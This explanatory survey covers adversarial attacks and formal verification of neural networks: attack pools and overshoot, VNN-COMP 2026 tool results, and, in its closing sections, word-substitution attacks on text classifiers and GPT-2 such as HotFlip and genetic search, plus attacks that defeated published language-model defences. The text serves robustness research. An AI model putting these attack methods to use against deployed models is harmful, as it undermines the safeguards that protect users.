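| Pool size | MNIST pool | Overshoot | CIFAR-10 pool | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PGD | 10.98% | DeepFool | 6.11% |
| 2 | PGD, C&W | 7.99% | DeepFool, PGD | 4.71% |
| 3 | PGD, C&W, Brendel & Bethge | 4.71% | DeepFool, PGD, C&W | 2.54% |
| 4 | The same and DeepFool | 4.36% | The same and Brendel & Bethge | 2.21% |
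| 7 | All | 4.09% | All | 2.21% |

FGSM and random noise added almost nothing to the pool of attacks. Used alone on MNIST, the Brendel & Bethge attack overshot the exact answer by 18.5%, more than PGD, BIM or C&W, yet removing it worsened the pool's results more than removing any other attack. It must have done well on images where the others did badly.

Marro and Lombardi published the adversarial inputs from the attacks and MIPVerify as a dataset called UG100. Anyone with a new attack can run it on the same networks and images to see how far its results are from the true minimum.

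### Attacking, defending and computational complexity

Marro and Lombardi also compared the difficulty of attacking a network with that of defending it. An attacker has to decide whether any input in the perturbation set changes the label, which is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Robust training requires deciding whether there are weights for which every input in the perturbation set keeps its label. They prove that this problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ, even for a single training image. Most complexity theorists believe that such problems would remain hard for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step.

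They offer this as a reason why new defences keep failing. The theorem is a worst-case result, and its proof uses specially built networks whose trainable parameters stand for the variables of a logic formula. Setting every weight to zero in an ordinary network gives all inputs the same label, which makes the network perfectly robust but useless. We therefore can't infer from the theorem how hard it is to train a robust and accurate digit classifier.

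A defence that runs when the network is used can reverse the asymmetry. Marro and Lombardi give the example of Counter-Attack, which runs an exact attack on every incoming input and flags the input if another label occurs within epsilon. If an attacker moves x to a misclassified x' at most epsilon away, Counter-Attack flags x' because x is within epsilon of it and has a different label. To evade the defence, an attacker who can move x further than epsilon has to find a misclassified input whose neighbours within epsilon all share its wrong label, and that problem is again Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

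The worst case can also be far from the typical one. In the two-neuron network with epsilon 0.1, Counter-Attack flags the error at (−0.9, −0.9), which is 0.067 from the boundary, but accepts the one at (−1, −1). It also flags (−0.8, −0.8), which the network classifies correctly. The exact version needs a complete verification for each prediction, so it would be practical only for small networks. If an ordinary attack replaced the verification, every flagged input would still be within epsilon of the boundary, but Counter-Attack could miss some adversarial inputs.

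### Attacks that search activation patterns

An attack can analyse the network as a verifier does without having to prove anything. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, optimised directly over the regions in which the network is linear. BaB-Attack, introduced by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, uses branch and bound to search through the on/off states of the neurons.

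In the two-neuron network at epsilon 1, for example, the lower bound on the margin is 0.25 with h2 off and −0.5 with h2 on. A search guided by these bounds tries the second case first, where the gradient points to the corner that gradient attacks from the centre miss. Unlike a verifier, an attack can also skip unpromising cases.

A general mixed-integer solver can run the same kind of search, but only on small networks and easy problems. BaB-Attack computes its bounds on a GPU and uses information from attacks that need little computation. Zhang and colleagues report that it succeeded more often than solver-based attacks, with less computation, and found adversarial inputs where attacks that search the input space had failed.

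Zhang said in a conference talk that no verifier could prove the test inputs robust, and that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps (half a million gradients per image) could find an error. Each time BaB-Attack succeeds, it shows that one of these undecided inputs is not robust. Because the test contains only undecided inputs, the success rate doesn't measure what share of all vulnerable inputs the usual attacks miss. BaB-Attack is now part of α,β-CROWN.

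Another weakness is that each random restart ignores the failed runs before it. In *Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Jaeckle (2022) trained a graph neural network, a network that takes a graph as its input, to use those failures to narrow the search in later runs.

### From small networks to large ones

A good pool of attacks can have an average overshoot of 4% and still be far from exact on some inputs. If the overshoot were 3.4% for 99 inputs out of 100 and 70% for the last, as in the two-neuron network, the average would be about 4.1%. R² could also stay high, since a single input has little effect on it.

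A small overshoot in distance can also cause a large error in robust accuracy. When epsilon is 0.1, an attack that always overshoots by 4% misses every input whose nearest error lies between about 0.096 and 0.1. The effect is negligible if few inputs fall in that range, but if training has pushed many of them there, the attack misses a large share of the vulnerable inputs. Such clustering may partly explain why PGD missed 43% of the vulnerable inputs on one of Tjeng and colleagues' networks, although a single PGD run is also weaker than a pool of seven attacks.

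The published averages leave out cases where the verifier, MIPVerify, had not proved its answer optimal. Marro and Lombardi excluded 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases for this reason, including 44% of the cases for one CIFAR-10 network. Nobody knows whether the attacks did as well on those inputs. If the overshoot on the excluded MNIST cases were 20%, the overall average would rise from about 4% to 6%.

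An attack's miss rate depends on more than the network's size. On Tjeng and colleagues' convolutional network with 48,064 neurons, PGD missed about 7% of the known vulnerable images at epsilon 0.1. On a network with the same architecture, trained for epsilon 0.3, it missed 34% at that epsilon. On their largest network, with 107,496 neurons, it missed 18%. These networks are far from typical because certified training had kept most of their neurons stable. An accurate network of the same size without such training could have many more local minima, and there are no exact distances for such a network to compare attacks against.

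None of these studies tests a defence that hides its gradient, and an attack's result against such a defence can be almost completely wrong. Attacks can also miss deliberately hidden counterexamples in small networks, as strong attacks did with most of those planted in SoundnessBench.

Carlini and colleagues suggest applying a new defence to a small network first and using verification to find the exact minimum distance to an adversarial input. A defence that doesn't increase this distance is unlikely to work on a large network. They acknowledge that an increase on the small network doesn't guarantee the defence will work at a larger scale.

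## Attacks and verifiers on the same benchmarks, and tools that combine them

Exact distances are available only for small networks, so they can't show how attacks and verifiers compare on larger or more varied ones. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers that began in 2020, runs many tools on the same problems. Most entrants search for counterexamples as well as proofs. The 2026 entrants also included a deliberately simple baseline and a tool that relies on sampling, so the results allow a rough comparison of the families.

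### The rules of the competition

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can report that the property holds, supply a counterexample, or give no answer. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Teams can choose 64 virtual processor cores without a graphics processor, or fewer cores with one. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools ran on 32 cores and a graphics processor.

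The time limit per problem depends on the benchmark. It was 20 seconds for a set of small text classifiers, 116 seconds for the ACAS Xu networks, and about 20 minutes on average for the largest image classifier. The organisers allow for each tool's start-up time and give no bonus for speed.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and scores zero if it gives no answer. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. But a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample that passes the organisers' check.

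The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 and the others get a proportional share, with negative totals counted as zero. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore has the same weight as one with 1,080. The regular track consists of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, with 3,373 problems in total. Six other benchmarks form an extended track.

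Penalties can decide a ranking. NeuralSAT correctly answered 963 of the 1,080 problems in the text benchmark safeNLP, but 86 penalties reduced its score there to zero. If it had given no answer on those 86 problems, it would have scored 89.2 there and finished third overall instead of fourth, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

### Counterexamples and proofs in 2026

The table shows regular-track results for seven of the thirteen tools, from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The last column combines wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples.

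| Place | Tool | Score | Counterexamples | Proofs | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |

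Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple, the baseline, to show how much a non-expert can achieve with simple techniques and modest hardware. It runs PGD first, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and alpha-CROWN, and stops if neither step succeeds. Much simpler methods were needed to find counterexamples than to prove that none existed. Without a graphics processor, SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Similarly, n2v found more counterexamples than NeuralSAT but fewer than half as many proofs.

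SobolBox treats the network as a black box. It spreads sample points evenly over the allowed inputs and picks those with the most extreme outputs. Starting from these, it runs a local optimiser and particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidates moves towards the best points found so far. It also runs Sign-OPT, the label-only attack, around the best points. It found 30% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but it entered only 11 of the 24 benchmarks. The 204 results listed as proofs in the table are reports based on this search, not mathematical proofs.

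Totals like these depend heavily on safeNLP, which supplies nearly a third of all problems and 662 of α,β-CROWN's 1,182 counterexamples. PGD did very well on safeNLP. Leaving that benchmark out lowers SuperSimple's share of counterexamples from 85% to 66% but raises SobolBox's share. On the ten other benchmarks SobolBox entered, it found 152 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 165.

The choice of problems also affects the proof counts. The designers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust. SuperSimple proved no properties on these benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN proved 266. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. The share of proofs that needed more than simple bounds therefore ranged from almost none to all.

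The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, which may favour its tool. On one of them, a set of stability problems for a drone controller, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything.

### Where the attacks fell short

Counterexample counts for each benchmark show which kinds of search work on it. A dash means the tool has no result for that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | SobolBox |
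|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 12 | – | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| SAT ReLU | 2 to 100 | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| CORA image classifiers | 784 or 3,072 | 127 | 126 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 38 | 35 | – |
| SoundnessBench | about 12,000 | 45 | 0 | – |

Sampling did better than SuperSimple's PGD on ACAS Xu, whose networks take five inputs, but much worse on safeNLP, whose networks take 30. On the image classifiers, PGD found nearly as many counterexamples as the full verifier.

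Gradients lose their advantage on SAT ReLU, a benchmark that encodes logic formulas, because its counterexamples require every input to be 0 or 1. SobolBox has a separate mode for such problems that rounds its sample points and searches only among 0s and 1s, which suits them better than following a gradient through fractional values.

SuperSimple found none of the planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench, while α,β-CROWN found 45. This benchmark accounts for more than half of the difference between the two tools on the 16 benchmarks where SuperSimple has results.

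The traffic-sign networks reduce many intermediate values to +1 or −1, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. On the 45 problems, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found one, and no tool proved any property.

Other networks are hard for verifiers but not for attacks. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so that the neuron is always on and outputs z. We can replace it with

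2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z)

This also equals z, but both new neurons can switch on or off. For a gradient attack, the function is essentially unchanged, while a verifier must handle two unstable neurons instead of none. On the benchmark built this way, SuperSimple found all 24 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, but only 28 of the 96 proofs.

### Why sampling cannot prove a property

SobolBox bases its proofs on the range of outputs it has found, which can be narrower than the true range but not wider. In the two-neuron network at epsilon 1, for example, a search that settles at (1, 1) would miss the error at (−1, −1) and report that the network is robust.

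Such reports can be wrong. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues credited SobolBox with 1,122 proofs on the regular track when they allowed no tolerance in checking counterexamples. When they also accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth, they counted 382 of those proofs as wrong. Some of these near misses may not be true violations, so the number of false proofs is uncertain.

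Most of the trouble came from safeNLP, where α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for 647. SobolBox received credit for 795 proofs, so at least 362 of them contradicted a counterexample from α,β-CROWN. Even under the stricter check, SobolBox lost points for only 21 answers on safeNLP and scored 64.4 out of 100.

In 2025, SobolBox found 10 counterexamples on SAT ReLU and received 33 penalties. By 2026 it had the special mode for 0s and 1s, which never reports a proof, and it found 49 counterexamples with no penalties. It also reported no proofs on safeNLP in 2026.

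The scoring system can also leave a real verifier's proofs unchecked. In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the vision-transformer benchmark, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, had 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images on which PGD found an adversarial input with 1,000 restarts, which makes false proofs hard to expose, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. No tool found a counterexample and ACT received no penalty, but nobody has independently confirmed the 77 proofs that α,β-CROWN did not match. In 2023, Marabou's proofs for a vision-transformer benchmark turned out to be unsound.

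### How large a network verifiers can handle

A network's number of parameters (weights and constants) is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on networks of very different sizes.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Perturbation set | Proofs | Counterexamples | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | Ring-shaped sets of flight states | 68 | 12 | 80 |
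| safeNLP text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | A box around variants of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Large regions of the input space | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Every colour value, by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Every colour value | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| MetaRoom object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Pixel changes from tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 100 |
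| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The whole square from −2 to 2 | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | A small range for each input | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Several of the largest networks have very few inputs. The image generators turn five numbers into a picture, which a second part of the network processes. A verifier can split a five-dimensional input region into small boxes, however many parameters the network has. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero.

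MetaRoom has thousands of inputs, but each can change only a little. Its perturbation sets contain the pixel values a camera could record if it moved by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by 0.00025 degrees. With ranges this small, most neurons stay either on or off throughout the perturbation set.

VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, is on the list partly because some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The first layer applies 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, at every position in the image. Changing a pixel that isn't on the edge therefore affects nine positions, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. Later layers spread the change more widely, but for many neurons it is too small to switch them on or off. The verifier still has to process a large network, but it may have few unstable neurons to split.

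Other VGG-16 problems let all 150,528 colour values vary. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who built the benchmark, does not give an epsilon in his description, so the 18 proofs are not evidence that the network is robust to visible changes across the whole image. PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 of the properties, and Vibecheck proved 16.

The vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG-16, but their attention mechanism makes them hard to verify. A transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to calculate how much each patch should influence the others. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the image, then applies a softmax to the results. In a ReLU network, the weights are fixed, so each layer is linear apart from its ReLUs.

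Products of variables are hard to bound tightly. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x·x lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors accumulate from layer to layer.

The designers therefore made the transformers shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism). They also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values by an amount that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which uses a fixed scale after training. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems undecided at an epsilon of 1/255. The two networks classify only about 60% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly.

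For even larger inputs, the competition's evidence comes only from attacks. A Collins Aerospace benchmark in the extended track has 1.2 million inputs. Four tools answered all six of its problems, and every answer was a counterexample.

### Turning other properties into attack problems

Many of these benchmarks check properties other than a classifier's label, such as whether an aircraft controller's output stays within a range. Standard attacks are designed for classification problems, so someone has to translate the property into one first.

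Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer presented the tool DNNF in their 2021 paper *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*. DNNF adds layers to the network that measure how far an output is from violating a property. An attack then tries to bring this distance down to zero.

Suppose the two-neuron network must never give class B a score between 0.5 and 0.65. Let B stand for that score and add two more ReLUs:

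v = max(0, 0.5 − B) + max(0, B − 0.65)

The value v is zero exactly when B is in the forbidden range. At the centre, B is 0.15 and v is 0.35. PGD with steps of 0.25 moves to (0.25, 0.25), where v is 0.2, and then to (0.5, 0.5), where v is 0.05. At (0.75, 0.75), B is 0.6 and v is zero. This input is a counterexample, even though the network classifies it correctly.

If a violation requires several conditions at once, v adds up the amounts by which they fail. If the property can be violated in several ways, each becomes a separate subproblem. DNNF builds a network for each one, while Agate, a newer tool by Shriver, combines them into a single network.

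Agate came last in the 2026 competition with 955 penalties, largely because a late bug made its counterexample files invalid. It received 661 of them on safeNLP, where α,β-CROWN found 662 counterexamples, so Agate's attack probably worked well there.

A sampling method can check the property directly at each point, so it needs no extra layers, but it still needs a number to guide the search. In their ACAS Xu experiments, Das, Mohalik and their colleagues derive this number from the property. If the property says that output 1 must not exceed output 2, their method searches for inputs that make output 1 as large as possible or output 2 as small as possible.

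The method shrinks its sampling box by picking one of the best points and one input coordinate at random, then narrowing that coordinate's range to exclude the worse points on either side. Optimising a single output ignores the other, so the search can favour points where both outputs rise.

The search was often orders of magnitude faster than the verifiers nnenum and Neurify, but the comparison covers only the time needed to find counterexamples. Das and Mohalik therefore suggest running the search first and passing the remaining problems to a complete verifier.

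### Attack first, then bounds, then splitting

Many of the competing tools start with a quick search for counterexamples, because a single one disproves the property. If the search fails, they compute a bound over the whole perturbation set. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, they split the problem into cases until they have an answer or run out of time.

The two-neuron network shows how the steps work together:

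- **At epsilon 0.8,** PGD from the centre ends at (0.8, 0.8) with a margin of 0.37, so it finds no error. CROWN then gives a lower bound of 0.1, which proves robustness.
- **At epsilon 1,** PGD from the centre fails again. CROWN's lower bound is 0.1875·(x1 + x2) − 0.125, which is lowest at (−1, −1). Running the network at that point gives a margin of −0.5, so the failed proof has led directly to a counterexample.

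Neither case needs a split, but the earlier example with neurons for x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 does, because it has no error for an attack to find and CROWN's bound is still negative.

The early search usually takes little time compared with a proof. On ten consecutive ACAS Xu problems in the 2026 results, α,β-CROWN found six counterexamples in 0.31 to 0.47 seconds each and produced four proofs in 2.2 to 2.5 seconds each. SuperSimple missed three of the six counterexamples. On safeNLP, SuperSimple's attack alone settled 61% of the problems. On a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming, no tool found any counterexample, so the search only added to the running time.

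Tools differ in how they carry out each step. NNV starts with a fixed number of random simulations instead of PGD. It then computes a rough set that contains all possible outputs and, if necessary, tighter sets and finally the exact one. Agate runs its attack and its verifier at the same time, which avoids having to decide how long to search before starting a proof. ACT adds fuzzing to branch and bound.

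Vibecheck, which came second, combines most of these techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning they largely described what they wanted and let the model write the code. They say its branch-and-bound solver may be new.

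Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and had the highest or joint highest score on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks. It received no penalties, so no other tool produced a valid counterexample to any of its 1,947 proofs. Vibecheck took first place on SoundnessBench with 39 counterexamples and 14 proofs, while α,β-CROWN lost 150 points there for one answer.

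## Text inputs and language models

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as pixels can, but only replaced with other words. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. GPT-2, a small language model that researchers often use for verification, has 50,257 tokens and 768 numbers per embedding. The network can process any list of 768 numbers, but only 50,257 of those lists correspond to tokens, so a gradient step almost always produces a list that doesn't match any token.

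### Which sentences count as slight changes

The number of changed words is not a suitable measure of the distance between two texts. Replacing "good" with "fine" or "bad" changes one word in a film review, but "bad" may also change the review's correct label. Researchers therefore list the changes they allow, such as typing errors, synonyms or added words. The word-level attack in *OutFlip* (2021) requires a replacement to be similar enough to the original word and the same part of speech.

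Synonym lists make the perturbation set finite. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four synonyms, and at most two words may change, there are 3,121 sentences to check. Running the network on all of them is a complete verification. If every word may change, there are about 95 trillion sentences. If any of GPT-2's tokens may appear in any of 20 positions, there are about 10^94 possible inputs.

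Inserting or deleting a word shifts all the later words, so the new sentence no longer matches the old one position by position. A box around each word's embedding therefore covers only replacements.

### Ranking substitutions by gradient

*HotFlip* (2017) introduced a white-box attack on classifiers that read text character by character, and the same method works on words. The gradient of the loss L at the current word's embedding gives an estimate for every possible swap:

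change in loss ≈ ∇L · (embedding of new word − embedding of old word)

One forward and one backward pass are enough to rank all single-token swaps by their estimated effect on the loss. A 20-token text has 1,005,120 such swaps with GPT-2's vocabulary, and testing each one directly would take as many runs of the network. But the estimate assumes that the loss is nearly linear between the embeddings of the old and new tokens, which may be far apart.

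To try this on the two-neuron network, let x1 and x2 be the embeddings of two words, each a single number. The original text is "good film", at (0, 0). The table gives the margin for every allowed combination of words, with each word's embedding in brackets.

| | film (0) | movie (0.5) | picture (−0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| good (0) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| fine (0.8) | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| decent (−1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.35 |

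The margin's gradient at "good film" is (−0.3, −0.3), so the estimated change in the margin is −0.3 × 0.8 = −0.24 for "fine", −0.15 for "movie", +0.27 for "picture" and +0.30 for "decent". HotFlip picks "fine", and the margin falls to 0.61, exactly as estimated. It then picks "movie", and the search ends at a margin of 0.46 with the label still correct. The only misclassified phrase is "decent picture", but its margin estimated from the original gradient is 1.42.

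HotFlip can also use beam search, which keeps several of the best candidates at each step. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) describes this as a way to look for changes that work together. Suppose the search runs the network on each candidate to get its true margin. A beam of two keeps "fine film" and "good movie", which both lead to "fine movie". A beam of three also keeps one of the two single swaps with a margin of 1.00, and one more swap from either of those produces the error.

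### Genetic search and fuzzing over words

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues applied a genetic algorithm like GenAttack's to text in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). Each mutation picks a word, finds its near neighbours in an embedding space built to place synonyms close together, discards those that a language model considers unlikely in context, and keeps the replacement that gives the wrong label the highest probability. The attack succeeded on 97% of the film reviews tested and on 70% of the examples in a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Human judges gave the original label to 92.3% of the film reviews that had fooled the model, so the substitutions may have changed the meaning of the rest.

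In the small example, crossing "decent film" with "good picture" can produce the error in one step. However, these two have the highest margins of the four single swaps, so selection is likely to drop them before the search can cross them.

A fuzzer would keep "good picture" because it switches neuron h1 off, which earlier inputs did not do. Replacing "good" with "decent" then produces the error. For text, the mutations can be misspellings, synonyms or changed names. Ensuring that the correct label stays the same is harder than for images, where a small epsilon is usually enough. Changing a single letter of text can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "now" becomes "not".

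### Certificates for word substitutions

Two papers from 2019 extended interval bounds to word substitutions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues compute the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a word and all its allowed replacements. They then pass the boxes for the whole sentence through the network once, which covers every combination of replacements, even when there are trillions.

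With all nine combinations allowed in the example, x1 lies between −1 and 0.8 and x2 between −0.9 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.89 on the margin, which is negative and so doesn't prove robustness. If we remove "decent" from the list, x1 + x2 is at least −0.9 and h2 is always off. The lower bound becomes 1 − 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.46, which equals the true minimum and proves all six remaining texts robust.

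Boxes give looser bounds when embeddings have more than one coordinate. Suppose a word lies at (0, 1) and its only synonym at (1, 0), and a neuron adds the two coordinates. Both words give 1, but the box also contains (1, 1), which gives 2 and corresponds to no word. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues avoid this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* by starting from a simplex, the smallest convex shape around the allowed points. In this example, the simplex is the line segment between the two words, where the sum is always 1. The advantage shrinks after the first layer, because interval bound propagation then puts a box around that layer's outputs.

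Both groups also used these bounds to train their classifiers. Under attack, Jia and colleagues' classifier was 75% accurate on film reviews, compared with 8% for an ordinary classifier and 35% for one trained on extra examples with random substitutions.

### What safeNLP verifies

safeNLP, the text benchmark in the verification competition, uses a small classifier and does not include a language model. The classifier receives 30 numbers that summarise a sentence, and the proof does not cover the encoder that produces those numbers.

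*NLP verification* (2025), by Marco Casadio and colleagues, calls the resulting problem the embedding gap. A verifier proves a statement about a geometric region, but that region may not match the set of sentences with the meaning the user cares about. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, nearly all far from any sentence the box was meant to cover. A paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

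The gap also affects counterexamples. A verifier's counterexample on safeNLP is a list of 30 numbers that violates the property. To turn it into an adversarial sentence, somebody must find a text that the encoder maps to those numbers, and there may be none. Images rarely have this problem, because almost any point in the perturbation set can be rounded to a displayable picture.

Casadio and colleagues propose ways to measure the gap between the regions used in verification and the meaning of the sentences they are supposed to represent. They also train and verify networks on regions that follow meaning more closely. This narrows the gap but can't close it, because no formula defines which sentences mean the same thing.

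### Measurements on language models

A language model scores every token at each step, so we can define a margin as the score of its usual next token minus the highest score of any other token. A negative margin is not necessarily an error. Both "good" and "great" are acceptable after "The film was", and replacing an earlier word with a synonym may reasonably change which one scores higher.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one content word at a time with a synonym from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. GPT-2's predicted next token changed for 21% of these paraphrases, which suggests that the model is not very stable. An attacker needs only one paraphrase that works. If a sentence had ten such paraphrases and they behaved independently, the prediction would stay the same for all ten only about 9% of the time.

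For some years, automated attacks on language models were bad at finding adversarial inputs, even when such inputs existed. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested this in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). They used brute force on GPT-2 to collect cases in which an adversarial input was known to exist, then ran ARCA and GBDA, two of the best attacks of the time, on the same cases. Both attacks, which use gradients, failed on most of them. Earlier failures to attack language models were therefore poor evidence that the models were robust. SoundnessBench also uses cases with known answers, but to expose faulty verifiers instead of weak attacks.

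Attacks have improved since then, mainly by using the gradient only to shortlist substitutions, then running the model to choose among them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers against twelve published defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. That result doesn't rank the methods, because a fair ranking would give each the same budget, and it isn't obvious how to convert an hour of a person's work into model queries.

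### How far proofs reach into a transformer

GPT-2 and most other language models are transformers, like the small image classifiers whose attention layers were hard to verify because they multiply varying quantities together. *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, which presented the first robustness verifier for such networks, describes a second difficulty, which is that attention mixes information between positions. A change to one word therefore affects the processing of all the others that can attend to it.

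Even a single attention head can be hard to verify. For one position, the head computes a score for each token it reads, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs a weighted average of the tokens' values. Each score is the product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the token being read. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that finding the head's worst output is NP-hard when the tokens vary within boxes and the query varies too, even with only two tokens. If the tokens can change only to substitutes from a given list, finding the exact worst output takes little computation.

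The reason is that each token's choice can be made separately. Let w be the exponential of a token's score and v its value, and suppose the query is fixed. With two tokens, the output exceeds 0.5 exactly when

w1·(v1 − 0.5) + w2·(v2 − 0.5) > 0

For a threshold of 0.5, each token contributes w(v − 0.5). Suppose token 1 has w = 1 and v = 1, contributing 0.5, while its synonym has w = 4 and v = 0.7, contributing 0.8. Token 2 has w = 1 and v = 0, contributing −0.5, while its synonym has w = 2 and v = 0.3, contributing −0.4. The larger contributions add up to 0.4, which is positive, so the output can exceed 0.5. With both synonyms, it is 3.4/6, or about 0.57. Trying other thresholds locates the exact maximum. For 20 tokens with five options each, we calculate 100 contributions per threshold instead of checking 95 trillion combinations. If the query also has substitutes, we repeat the calculation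 for each one.

This shortcut works for one number computed from one head's output. The next layer combines the outputs of many heads and positions, and the substitution that is worst for one output may not be worst for another, so the substitutions can no longer be chosen independently.

For continuous changes, Ataei gives a bound whose error shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size. Halving the perturbation halves how far the head's output can move and cuts the error to about a quarter. On all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, this bound was tighter than those from CROWN and alpha-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Here too, bound propagation adds up worst cases that cannot all occur together. Ataei's perturbations apply to the vectors that each head reads, so the certificates do not cover the full model's next-token prediction.

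*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses next-token prediction for the whole 124-million-parameter GPT-2. It uses zonotopes, which *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. Unlike separate intervals, a zonotope can represent two quantities rising and falling together. Computing how all 50,257 next-token scores respond to the input would take too much computation, so the method builds its zonotope for a limited number of them.

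At a radius of 0.002 around the embeddings, the method certified 54% of 50 samples with a safety factor of 1.5, but PGD found violations of some of these certificates. Raising the factor to 2.0 removed the violations and lowered the certified share to 40%. A bound that depends on a factor adjusted in this way is not strictly sound.

The radius of 0.002 is also tiny compared with the entries of GPT-2's token embeddings, which are typically around 0.1 in size. A change that small is very unlikely to turn one ordinary word into another, so such a certificate probably doesn't cover any rewording.

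Ladner and Althoff use larger, more meaningful sets. They take the convex hull of the embeddings of each word's synonyms and combine the hulls for a whole sentence. Verifiers cannot yet propagate such a set through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time, using the hull of the values that sampled paraphrases produce at that layer. They apply this to sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's values as a short list of features that people can label. The verifier bounds how much the values reconstructed from those features can differ from the layer's actual values.

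Training on the verifier's bounds cut that maximum error by about 90% at layer 6, but only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 when words were replaced with synonyms. The separate proofs can be joined into one for the whole model only if every value a block can produce is in the set verified for the next block. At layer 6, the verified set was still about five times too small.

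Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, consider formal verification computationally infeasible for modern language models, which are far larger than GPT-2 and often available only as a black box. They instead adapt a statistical method called RoMA to estimate a model's robustness while it runs. Like any sampling method, it would almost certainly miss an error that occurred in only one of 95 trillion rewordings.
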